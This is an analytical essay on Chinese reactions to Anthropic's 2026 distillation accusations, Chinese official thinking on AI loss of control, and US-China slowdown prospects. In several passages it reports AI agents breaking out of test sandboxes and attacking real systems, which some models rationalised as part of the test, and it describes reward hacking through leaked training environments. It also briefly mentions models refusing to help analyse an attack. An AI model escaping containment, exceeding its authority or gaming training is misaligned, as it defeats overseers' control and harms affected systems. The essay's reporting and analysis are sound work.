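Anthropic's post included no response from the three labs, but Chinese media commented widely. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* describes a common complaint that Anthropic had trained its models on text taken from the internet without permission. The complaint has some force, although it doesn't obviously involve anything like fake accounts or broken contracts. The business site 36Kr thought Anthropic was invoking the China threat to win a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

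Part of Anthropic's evidence was that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. A column on the news site Guancha called this an inadvertent advertisement for open-source AI, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can see a good deal about who is using it. Anyone in China who worried about that now had a practical reason to prefer a model they could run themselves.

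### September: the advisory and the report

The American government took up the accusation on September 8, shortly before planned talks between Trump and Xi (Associated Press, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA called distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They wrote that by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had also used Claude Opus.

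Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Every Claude model on the list came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, and their wider claim could still be right. But Chen and Li complained that the agencies had provided no evidence, and mistakes like these make it harder to accept their other claims without it.

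The agencies also advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. This could make the copied data less useful. But Anthropic had reported that resellers mix distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so an ordinary programmer using the same reseller might get a deliberately worse answer without knowing it. Anthropic had said in February that it wanted countermeasures that wouldn't harm legitimate customers.

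Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report that covered spies, scammers and makers of surveillance systems as well as distillation. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distillation, including Zhipu, Alibaba and the phone maker Xiaomi. Anthropic said operators linked to Alibaba had reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, an average of about one request per account every 100 seconds. At that rate, they would have matched MiniMax's February total in less than five days.

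Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and others of misusing their own users' data, 财新网 (Caixin) reported. As 艾智 explained on the Chinese portal Phoenix in *Anthropic为安全踩刹车* (2026), the companies had allegedly fed these users' conversations with Chinese models into Claude and trained on Claude's replies. This accusation was new, and because the victims would mostly be Chinese, it was the only one that might have won Anthropic some sympathy in China.

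China's Commerce Ministry denied the advisory's charge on the industry's behalf and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against the companies. Huxiu published a more candid response on September 12, *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* ("The founders of China's large-model companies are politically stupid", 2026) by 野生编辑部. The essay faults Anthropic for using the phrase "distillation attack" to cover three separate matters: breach of contract, fraud with fake accounts, and silently forwarding users' requests. The writer thought Anthropic wanted Congress to make training on another model's outputs illegal, even though a court could treat it as a commercial dispute.

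But the essay doesn't deny that the labs distil. It criticises founders who asked only whether they could obtain Claude's reasoning and climb the rankings. It argues that ByteDance banned distillation because TikTok's troubles in America had taught the company how a business dispute becomes a matter of national security. The writer didn't want other labs to give up distillation completely, because it is one way to catch up, but suggested that they use prepared questions and keep real users' data out of it.

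Chinese readers also had a new reason to doubt Anthropic's openness to outside checks. On September 9, Chen and Li cited a *Financial Times* report that the company had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release. Some people in the British government feared that American companies were going along with Washington's protectionism. On September 12, Amodei offered lasting access to evaluators such as METR.

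### Liu Shengyu's post

The angriest well-known response to Anthropic came from Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who is himself afraid of AI. Around September 13, he wrote on his personal blog that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he admitted that he was putting it dramatically. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reported that the post had more than 100,000 views in two days. Zhang (2026) translates several passages in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, and calls the comparison abhorrent.

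The rest of the post is more thoughtful. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic efficiently on a chip. He expects AI to write them as well as he does within six months to a year, and he mourns the loss of a skill he spent years perfecting. He keeps working because slacking off, or even sabotaging a training run, wouldn't save his job while other companies continued. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. In July, Leo Gao of OpenAI had given much the same explanation for why no lab stops alone.

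Liu wants the most advanced models to be open and cheap because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share them. He thinks society may move toward one of two extremes. In one, which he calls communism, AI greatly improves people's standard of living. He cut short his description of it, saying he was worried about the censors. In the other, which he names after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few technology companies control most resources, and a tiny minority uses the best AI while everyone else has weak versions.

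This is a different complaint from fear marketing. Liu thinks the best model could determine what kind of society people live in, so it matters who owns it. Ownership would matter less if the labs were only exaggerating what their models could do. Liu is mainly worried about a few companies controlling AI, while Amodei's September warning was about AI that nobody controls.

Zhang found that some of Liu's readers did dismiss Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmist, while others called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Overall, the comments strongly supported Liu, and prominent Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked him to take it down. The next day, Liu added that he hadn't meant the post to be about Anthropic and was giving only his personal opinion.

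Liu and Amodei both think that AI in the wrong hands would be a disaster, and each takes this as a reason for his own side to keep building it.

Zhang thinks Chinese observers are hostile because they find it hard to believe Amodei means what he says about democracy. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer, she told a Chinese attendee that Amodei sincerely wants democracies to lead in AI and therefore supports export controls. The man was baffled that there was nothing more to it. Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing look for a profit motive or a coordinated plot against China in the same American posts and papers that everyone else reads.

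In her view, technologists are angry for another reason. Until recently they thought they shared a project with their American counterparts, and they are now discovering that some of them believe they are fighting a new Cold War. The Huxiu essay likewise observes that Chinese founders read the same papers as the Americans, also believe in AGI, and see themselves as competitors in a global technical contest, while their foreign rivals already see them as part of China's national strategy.

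If Zhang is right, Anthropic can't win trust in China by proving that it is sincere, because a company that supports chip controls out of conviction probably won't change its position when they stop being profitable, as a company motivated by profit might.

### Open weights as a safeguard

Chinese writers had contrasted open models with American monopoly before Liu did. Lu's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* analyses an essay making this contrast in *Beijing Cultural Review*, an influential platform for Chinese liberal intellectuals. ChinAI, the newsletter that published her analysis, criticised the essay's comparisons as too crude.

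The better version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions, including DeepSeek's. People who have downloaded a model can keep using it after its developer changes policy or a government issues an order like the one in June. Open weights also lower prices, because any company with enough chips can offer the same model. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) reports that Chinese companies released three models in two months that were nearly as powerful as the best American models and far cheaper. If that continues, frontier AI could become a low-margin business, making it harder for a few companies to accumulate the wealth that Liu fears.

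Few people would run such a model at home. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory just to load, or 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most users would still depend on a hosting company, but they could switch to another one that offered the same model.

Developers use Chinese models heavily. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens each model processes. According to its data, which Chen and Li cite from an industry outlet, Chinese models had more weekly use than American ones for 19 straight weeks up to September 6, and four of the five most-used models were Chinese. Tencent's Hunyuan Hy4-preview came first with 14.7 trillion tokens, up 379 percent from the week before.

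These figures cover one marketplace and exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. When a preview model's traffic nearly quintuples in a week, a launch or free trial may also explain much of the increase. The ranking groups models by country, so it doesn't measure how much of the use depends on open weights. Still, nearly 200 American startups have asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, so the models' appeal isn't limited to people who dislike Anthropic.

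Liu's proposal faces the same safety objection as Tang's. A company that wrongly keeps a model closed can still release it later, but nobody can recall weights after their release.

Liu could reply that a monopoly might be permanent too, and he asked readers to imagine Anthropic controlling the best AI forever. Permanent control seems unlikely while the best open models are only months behind. But Amodei wants to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, and Liu's worry becomes more reasonable as that lead grows.

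Anthropic adds that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a lab copying Claude mostly wants useful answers, not refusals. A developer can train its own safeguards into the model, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3, but people who download the weights can remove much of that training.

### Culture and public opinion

Other explanations for Chinese scepticism have little to do with Anthropic's conduct. Lily Kuo's *New York Times* report of September 27, which The Straits Times republished as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. An AI-generated summary printed with the article makes the very broad claim that Chinese culture sees AI as a part of nature, in contrast to the apocalyptic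 view common in the West.

The July intrusion is a reason to doubt that people could stop an AI by cutting its power. According to 艾智, one of OpenAI's agents first got past the network boundary of its test environment on May 26. Hugging Face detected the attack on July 14, and OpenAI identified itself as the source a week later. People can't cut the power until they notice that something is wrong, and a blackout in China wouldn't stop copies running abroad.

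alkjash (2026), in *On Social Reality in China*, offers a more personal account, labelled "intuitions and anecdotes". The writer moved from China to the United States at the age of four, and draws on conversations with older immigrants and on Chinese dramas, games and web novels. Two of the essay's four themes bear on Anthropic. One is a deep cynicism about human nature, in which people expect others to be out to get them. Someone with that outlook would look for the trick in a rival's safety warning. The other is a nationalism rooted in insecurity and in memories of foreign humiliation, which would make chip controls and accusations of copying especially painful.

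alkjash warns that younger Chinese people have rejected some of these attitudes, so the essay may be a poor guide to engineers of Liu's generation. General cynicism also doesn't explain why Anthropic attracts more hostility than Google DeepMind, whose leader endorsed the same slowdown. Anthropic's sales ban and its repeated accusations explain that better.

Surveys suggest that the Chinese public is much more positive about AI than the American public. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents, but fewer than 45 percent of Americans, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. That makes warnings of catastrophe less persuasive in China, whoever issues them. But the question measures people's overall view of AI, so the results are little evidence of whether they think AI could escape control or whether they trust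 Anthropic.

Optimism about AI can also hide fear. Asterisk argues that in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, the two can look the same from outside. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* finds signs of growing anxiety in Chinese search data. Someone like Liu could honestly tell a pollster that AI will do more good than harm and still expect it to take over the work he loves within a year.

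## Do Chinese institutions think AI could escape human control?

Chinese regulators raised the risk of losing control of AI in an official document in September 2024, two years before Amodei's essay. The first AI Safety Governance Framework said they could not rule out a future AI that obtained resources on its own, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power. Such an AI might compete with people for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

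The Chinese government considers loss of human control over AI a real danger, even though Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering." But Chinese officials disagree about how urgent the danger is, and most of what they have written about it is not binding.

### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is responsible for catching spies and protecting the Party's hold on power. On September 13 he published an essay on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reproduced his six risks in order:

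1. *Political security.* Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply.
2. *Cyberattacks.* AI finds security flaws in bulk and links them into complete attacks, so attackers need less skill and money.
3. *Espionage and leaks.* Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and careless Chinese users type secrets into foreign products.
4. *Foreign monopoly.* Certain countries restrict technology in the name of national security.
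5. *Social governance.* Opaque algorithms amplify prejudice, nobody knows who is liable for automated decisions, and the law lags behind.
6. *War.* Algorithms increasingly decide who holds the initiative on the battlefield.

Loss of control is not one of the six. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Chen does not mention human extinction either. In most of his examples, the harm comes from people misusing AI, and in the fourth it comes from a foreign government refusing to share it.

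A minister responsible for political security will naturally put it first, so the order is limited evidence of what the whole government believes. Chen's second risk is also closer to Amodei's worry than its label suggests. He described a stage in which attack and defence are fully automatic and AI fights AI. Amodei feared that agents might start such an attack without being told to, but a power company would need many of the same defences in either case.

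Chen also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the models that mark this new stage. Mythos is the best example for critics who call AI warnings fear marketing, but Chen, China's security minister, evidently thought the danger was real enough to warn officials about. He didn't treat Anthropic's announcement as a sales pitch, though he may have been wrong about the danger or had his own reasons to exaggerate a foreign threat.

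The essay has no legal force. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen asked for a platform to monitor AI risks and warn of them early, stronger security reviews, and faster progress on laws covering AI research and use. He also wanted more research on Chinese chips and software. In the part Cowhig translates, Chen calls innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline.

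Four days later, his ministry released details of a case in which AI "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum", according to a China News Service headline. In the headline, AI itself is the culprit, which is not true of any of Chen's six risks.

### What Framework 3.0 added

On September 14, the day Guo spoke, the national standards committee TC260 published the third version of the framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the internet regulator guided the work and that research institutes and companies helped draft it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and treats the previous version as a guide to how the country's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk.

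The 2024 version said that a future AI might escape human control. The 2025 version added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and it made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

The 2026 version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, keeps that principle. Its preface says AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control.

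Two days earlier, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given much the same reason for slowing down. The committee can hardly have copied him, since its document runs to about 130 pages in Chinese and English. They seem to have come to this worry separately, or at least from the same evidence.

They drew a different practical conclusion, though. The framework's opening principles make promoting innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), with preventing risk as the starting point and goal of governance. The preface mentions automated cyberattacks and harm spreading into the physical world before self-acceleration, which it introduces as a longer-term prospect. In the Chinese text, the risks of applying AI take up about six pages, those inherent in the technology three, and those from its wider effects two. Page counts are a crude measure, but they fit Chen's ranking better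 than Anthropic's.

The largest practical change concerns agents. CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) interviewed Wen Yuheng, a Beijing law scholar, who said the new version lists the risks of agents and of embodied AI, such as robots, separately. Earlier rules mostly dealt with human conduct that had moved online. Wen thinks the direction has reversed, because an agent's online actions can now affect the physical world. The longest of the document's three appendices is a nine-page framework for managing agents.

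Chen's figures suggest why agents matter. He wrote that China had more than 500 million users of AI products by June and processed over 140 trillion tokens a day. That is about 280,000 tokens per user per day, far more than a person would read, so businesses and agents must account for much of it.

Wen also explained that the framework is guidance, not compulsory law. It can't force a lab to delay training a model, but Chinese companies have some reason to follow it, because regulators can judge a company against it during inspections and compliance may win customers' trust.

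Other rules go further on agents. Guidelines that the internet regulator and other agencies issued in May require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They name "operational loss of control" as a risk and say users should keep the final decision. In August *People's Daily* also mentioned a mandatory national standard for agent safety that the government had commissioned. These measures cover agents people already use, whereas Amodei also worries about what happens inside a lab before a model is released.

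Outside checks on AI in China are still developing. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre run by the internet regulator, said that China still lacked routine expert testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Another official described a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. China has not made a proposal like Amodei's for evaluators who work inside the labs.

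### Whose control does Xi mean?

Xi Jinping's words matter more than the framework's, though neither is law. He made his July remark about human control at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where he also asked the authorities to watch both the risks inherent in AI and those from its use. He has since repeated the remark to Trump, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

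In the speech, Xi posed four "questions of the times" about AI and offered four recommendations, one of which was to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is safe and controllable. Two months later, Framework 3.0 stated the aim of finding the right answers to the four questions and adopted that recommendation almost word for word as a guiding principle.

"Human control" is ambiguous. A Party official may want AI to be controllable so that it doesn't contradict the Party. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so a document on "AI 安全" might be about rogue models, hackers or forbidden opinions. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned Western researchers against assuming that the two countries' views were converging. Its examples of this assumption included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's statement that "China cares about the same safety risks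 as us."

That caution is sensible for a single phrase in a speech, but it doesn't apply to the first framework, because an AI that copies itself and competes with people for power is not a censorship problem. The drafters had many things in mind, including loss of control in the sense Anthropic uses.

### The Party press on the July intrusion

Party publications had also treated the Hugging Face intrusion as proof that AI could escape control, weeks before they argued with Amodei. On July 24, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal, published a commentary by Zhong Yan saying that something humanity had long worried about had finally happened. Zhong compared OpenAI's agents to a student who climbs out of an exam hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers.

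The commentary then described a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up more and more of the earth to make them, without malice. Zhong argued that approving every sentence a model produces does not guarantee that its actions are safe in combination, because an agent can combine thousands of harmless steps into a plan its designers never imagined. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely. He also gave the opposing view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real.

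He blamed the American approach, which he thought left too much to the market and paid little attention to safety. He also asked the world's leading AI companies to develop the technology prudently. Seven weeks later, Amodei proposed that they do so, and the *Global Times* accused him of following a Cold War script.

*People's Daily* took a similar line on August 6, in a commentary by Meng Fanzhe that Xinhua republished. Meng accepted that OpenAI's models had gone out of control and that governance had not kept up. But he also used the incident to argue for Chinese products. Several closed models had refused to analyse the attack because of their guardrails, so Hugging Face's engineers used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead. Meng concluded that open models help build stronger defences. Using a frightening incident to recommend a product in this way resembles what Chinese critics call fear marketing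 when American companies do it.

In November, *Qiushi* published an article about an "intelligence explosion" that could threaten human survival. The statistician I. J. Good coined the term in 1965 for the result of unchecked recursive self-improvement. *Qiushi* prints Xi's speeches as well as essays by officials and scholars, so publication there shows that the Party considers a view respectable but doesn't make it policy. Still, the journal would be very unlikely to print such an article if the leadership thought the whole subject was American advertising.

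The most useful official contribution came from Hu Naying, who helps lead work on safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. In an October 28 article in a Xinhua newspaper, she wrote that her institute had tried to reproduce the incidents and that, under certain conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems.

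Hu thought the incidents did not prove that AI was generally out of control, let alone conscious. She noted that some tests had switched off protections that public products have, and that looking up an answer does less harm than breaking into a working system. But she also wrote that some models had recognised that a target was probably real, rationalised it as part of the test, and continued. She recommended disconnecting the machine from the internet rather than relying on an instruction not to use it, and having a person confirm any action involving money, important data or factory equipment.

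Hu's article is better evidence than the commentaries because researchers who saw the behaviour in their own tests don't have to trust OpenAI's or Anthropic's account of it. It is also calmer than Amodei's essay. Hu thought there was time to act before the risks spread widely, and she proposed independent testing before the release of highly autonomous models, but not a general slowdown.

### Scientists who would go further

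Some prominent Chinese scientists want to slow AI development. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for this in a February interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, published by China Daily as *Superintelligence development* (2026). He distinguished AGI, which he regards as a tool of roughly human ability, from superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect and might have its own goals. He said even a small mismatch between a superintelligence and human values could be catastrophic.

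Zeng expects today's main alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to fail at that point. In this method, people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. It depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which they may not be able to do with a system that thinks in ways they can't follow. Zeng would like AI to develop its own empathy and moral intuition, whereas Tang Jie plans to write ethical axioms into the model. Neither man has shown how to do what he proposes.

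Zeng also assumes that superintelligence would be conscious, but the argument doesn't depend on this. Hu points out that behaviour resembling deception can do harm whether or not the model has anything like human intentions.

Zhang Hongjiang founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, and is now a partner in a venture capital firm. In Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (September 29, 2026), he called on companies to put more effort into testing models for reliability and safety than into extending what they can do. "This is what we should start doing today," he said. The July intrusion worried him because nobody had designed the model to do harm.

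He compared AI with nuclear power, where he said most research money now goes to safety. He was blunter than any official about the risk that a rival might catch up during a pause, saying, "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival." As an investor in technology companies, he had little to gain financially from saying this, and he said it when the Chinese press was mostly attacking Americans who wanted to slow down.

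Other Chinese scientists put misuse first, as Chen does. In April a group that included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Zhang Yaqin, who founded the university's institute for AI industry research, met in London with Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. This was the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety, a series the four men started in 2023. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the group's statement, which is mostly about criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The signers expected groups with very few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. Near the end, they list loss of control among the later risks and say cyberattacks should serve as a warning of them.

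This is evidence against reading the Chinese ranking as indifference, since Bengio and Russell are among the world's best-known people warning about rogue AI. They evidently thought misuse was a more urgent subject for a joint appeal, or an easier one to agree on. The signers also wanted governments and developers to set thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, backed by a legal agreement. They considered delay especially important for open-weight models, and Tang's letter is weak on this point.

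### AGI, superintelligence and ten people per company

Chinese labs might agree with all this and still do little about it if they took AGI seriously but not superintelligence. A company that expects AI to become about as capable as a good engineer will worry about faulty products and hackers, but it has less reason to study how to control something much smarter than its staff.

This explanation doesn't fit well with what the labs' leaders write. Tang's July letter, for example, was about aligning superintelligence as well as building it. According to Thorbecke, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has argued that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. If so, outsiders who search Chinese papers for American terms will underestimate both how much of this work Chinese researchers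 are doing and how worried they are.

Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, offered another explanation. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the kind of risk the Americans were debating, and said developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks". Xu's reasoning resembles Amodei's view of the 2023 models, but Chinese models are past that stage. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, during cybersecurity testing this summer. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, co-wrote a company paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

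The labs' staffing supports the sceptical view better than their statements do. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) estimates that the main Chinese AI companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. For comparison, METR alone sent six people to work inside Anthropic.

The estimate is rough. CMLKevin and Sun have some inside knowledge because they run a Chinese AI safety community whose courses attract lab employees. But they give the figure only to the best of their knowledge, and their post also invites donations. The figure probably excludes people who keep models within China's censorship rules and engineers who do safety work as part of another job. Even three times the estimate would be small for companies that hope to automate AI research.

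CMLKevin and Sun also give an example of what understaffing can lead to. Xiaomi published the practice environments it had used to train its MiMo v2.6 model, and two-thirds of them leaked information through the code's change history. A model can learn to look for such leaks instead of solving the problem. Amodei had admitted to a similar problem at Anthropic, so the weakness exists in both China and the United States. Lab employees told CMLKevin and Sun that project leaders prefer to put senior researchers on capabilities, and that people widely consider slowing the development cycle too great a sacrifice.

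That suggests competition explains the neglect better than disbelief in superintelligence. Broken environments cause problems in today's models, so even a lab that cared only about AGI would have good reason to fix them.

### Who denies the danger?

The critics of the American warnings disagree about the danger more than their shared phrase "fear marketing" suggests. The table is based on their quoted remarks.

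| Speaker | On the danger | On the Americans who warn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry | No view given | "Fearmongering" disrupts global governance |
| *Global Times* commentary | Real, including loss of control | They want to contain China |
| Liu Shaoshan, robotics researcher | Companies have reason to exaggerate it | They profit from seeming powerful |
| Zhang Xiaorong, institute director | No view given | The slowdown suits Anthropic's share sale and its hold on the rules |
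| 影子备忘录, TMTPost columnist | The worry can be real | The marketing can be real too |
| Hayward, TMTPost writer | The accidents may be real | The sequence looks staged |
| Liu Shengyu, DeepSeek researcher | Fears AI himself | Anthropic should not control the best models |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Safety constraints must tighten as AI improves | Their warnings are a reason for urgency |

Liu Shaoshan comes closest to denying the danger, but he was describing an incentive to overstate it, and some danger could still exist. Some of Liu Shengyu's readers went further and dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmist. Tang's reported remark about safety before AGI would also be close to denial if he meant that safety work could wait, but his letter suggests he didn't.

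For most of the others, the charge is about motives. They can accept that AI might escape control and still think Anthropic is using that risk to sell shares or keep chips from China. The official bodies go further than most commentators in accepting the danger, since TC260's drafters warn about self-improving AI in their preface.

According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the prevailing view among Chinese policymakers is that AI is powerful but governable. Amodei also thinks AI is governable, if the labs have more time. The official Chinese texts contain no comparable request for time. They call for standards, testing and tighter limits on agents while keeping development as the first priority, so a lab with ten people working on alignment would have to keep up with the pace of development.

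## Would China agree to slow down?

Many Americans who fear losing control of AI still oppose slowing down, because they expect China to carry on. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, breaks their reasoning into four steps:

1. American labs have to slow down, or they may build something nobody can control.
2. They can't slow down unless China does too.
3. China won't.
4. So the American labs can't slow down.

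Thompson, a journalist, had heard this from people who first admitted they were not China experts, so he asked a dozen experts.

Amodei rejects part of step 2 because he thinks the democracies can slow down alone by the size of their lead. The Chinese critique matters most for step 3, "China won't", because Beijing's answer depends partly on what Washington offers and whether Beijing believes it. An official who thinks the warnings are advertising will expect the American labs to speed up again once they have sold their shares. One who thinks the warnings are meant to contain China will expect terms that keep China behind. Either official would refuse, and Americans could then cite the refusal as proof of step 3.

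American politicians have made this suspicion easy to believe. On September 15, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a *Global Times* report (Qi, 2026), quotes Chinese experts who concluded that Americans for and against slowing down both wanted to contain China.

Some people who know both countries think step 3, the idea that China would keep racing while America slowed down, is wrong. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls that idea "complete BS". Nobody has tested his view or the opposite one, because neither government has disclosed any American offer of a joint slowdown.

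### When would slowing down pay?

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, though both would prefer that both stop. But he doubts that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", and says nuclear security specialists doubt it too. If they are right, a country that slowed down and fell behind would suffer only a limited loss.

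Whether China is in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how it ranks the outcomes. The scores in the table are invented. Higher is better for China, and "chips" means that Washington lifts its export controls in return.

| | America slows down | America continues |
|---|---|---|
| China continues | 3 | 2 |
| China slows down, with chips | 4 | 0 |
| China slows down, without chips | 2.5 | 0 |

If Beijing thinks the chance that America will really slow down is *p*, continuing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, or *p* + 2. Slowing down in return for chips scores 4*p*, which is better if *p* is above two-thirds. Slowing down without the chips scores 2.5*p*, which is always less than *p* + 2, so Beijing should refuse even if it is certain that America will slow down.

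The marketing and containment accusations therefore weaken the offer in different ways. Readers who think the warnings are marketing will put *p* low, and the labs can raise it by visibly slowing down, as Anthropic began to do in November. Readers who accept Huxiu's "game of chicken" account, in which the labs badly want governments to stop them, would put *p* high. The containment accusation is about the terms of the offer, so whether it includes chips matters more.

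China might also slow down without an agreement. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic research centre in Washington, told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and hope to piggyback on American work on alignment and security. Labs with that strategy have good reason to let the Americans slow down first. If the Americans did, Chinese labs would also have less to copy, so step 3 could be true of Chinese policy and still overstate how fast Chinese models would improve.

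### What Trump and Xi agreed in Washington

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. Trump had shown no interest in a slowdown. On September 13 he likened AI's critics to "very negative forces" imagining things that would not happen, according to a Reuters report cited in Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026). The next day he made his "SICK conspiracy" remark. Xi was more measured and again said AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

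The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government mentioned a slowdown in its account. AI comes seventh in the list of eight results that Xinhua published.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese accounts, which also differ. The White House fact sheet announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange will take place "by November 2026". The Chinese version calls it an AI dialogue and puts the next exchange "in November".

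The disagreement about the name goes beyond translation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". When a reporter asked about this on September 26, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China took the American position seriously and respected the American term. The spokesperson did not say that China would use the term, and it does not appear in the Chinese record.

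Trump's term also makes the talks sound narrower than they are. He uses it for AI in general because he dislikes the term "AI", while researchers use it in a narrower sense. An American who reads only the title could think the two presidents had set up talks specifically on the danger that worries Hubinger and Zeng Yi. The talks may include that danger, but the agreement covers every kind of AI.

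Economic officials had prepared the channel at talks in New York, where they discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

The July intrusion suggests how the channel could help. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might easily have mistaken it for an attack by the US government. A prompt call could have corrected the mistake, but OpenAI didn't identify itself as the source until a week after Hugging Face noticed the intruders. No one can send a warning through the channel until someone in the responsible country knows what has happened.

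People compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow set up that hotline in June 1963, signed a partial ban on nuclear tests two months later, and agreed on the first limits on missiles nine years after that. So a hotline can come before restraint, but it doesn't itself restrain either side. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported no major breakthrough at the summit, though Wang Zichen of a Beijing think tank thought the working-level contacts could bring more lasting stability to relations.

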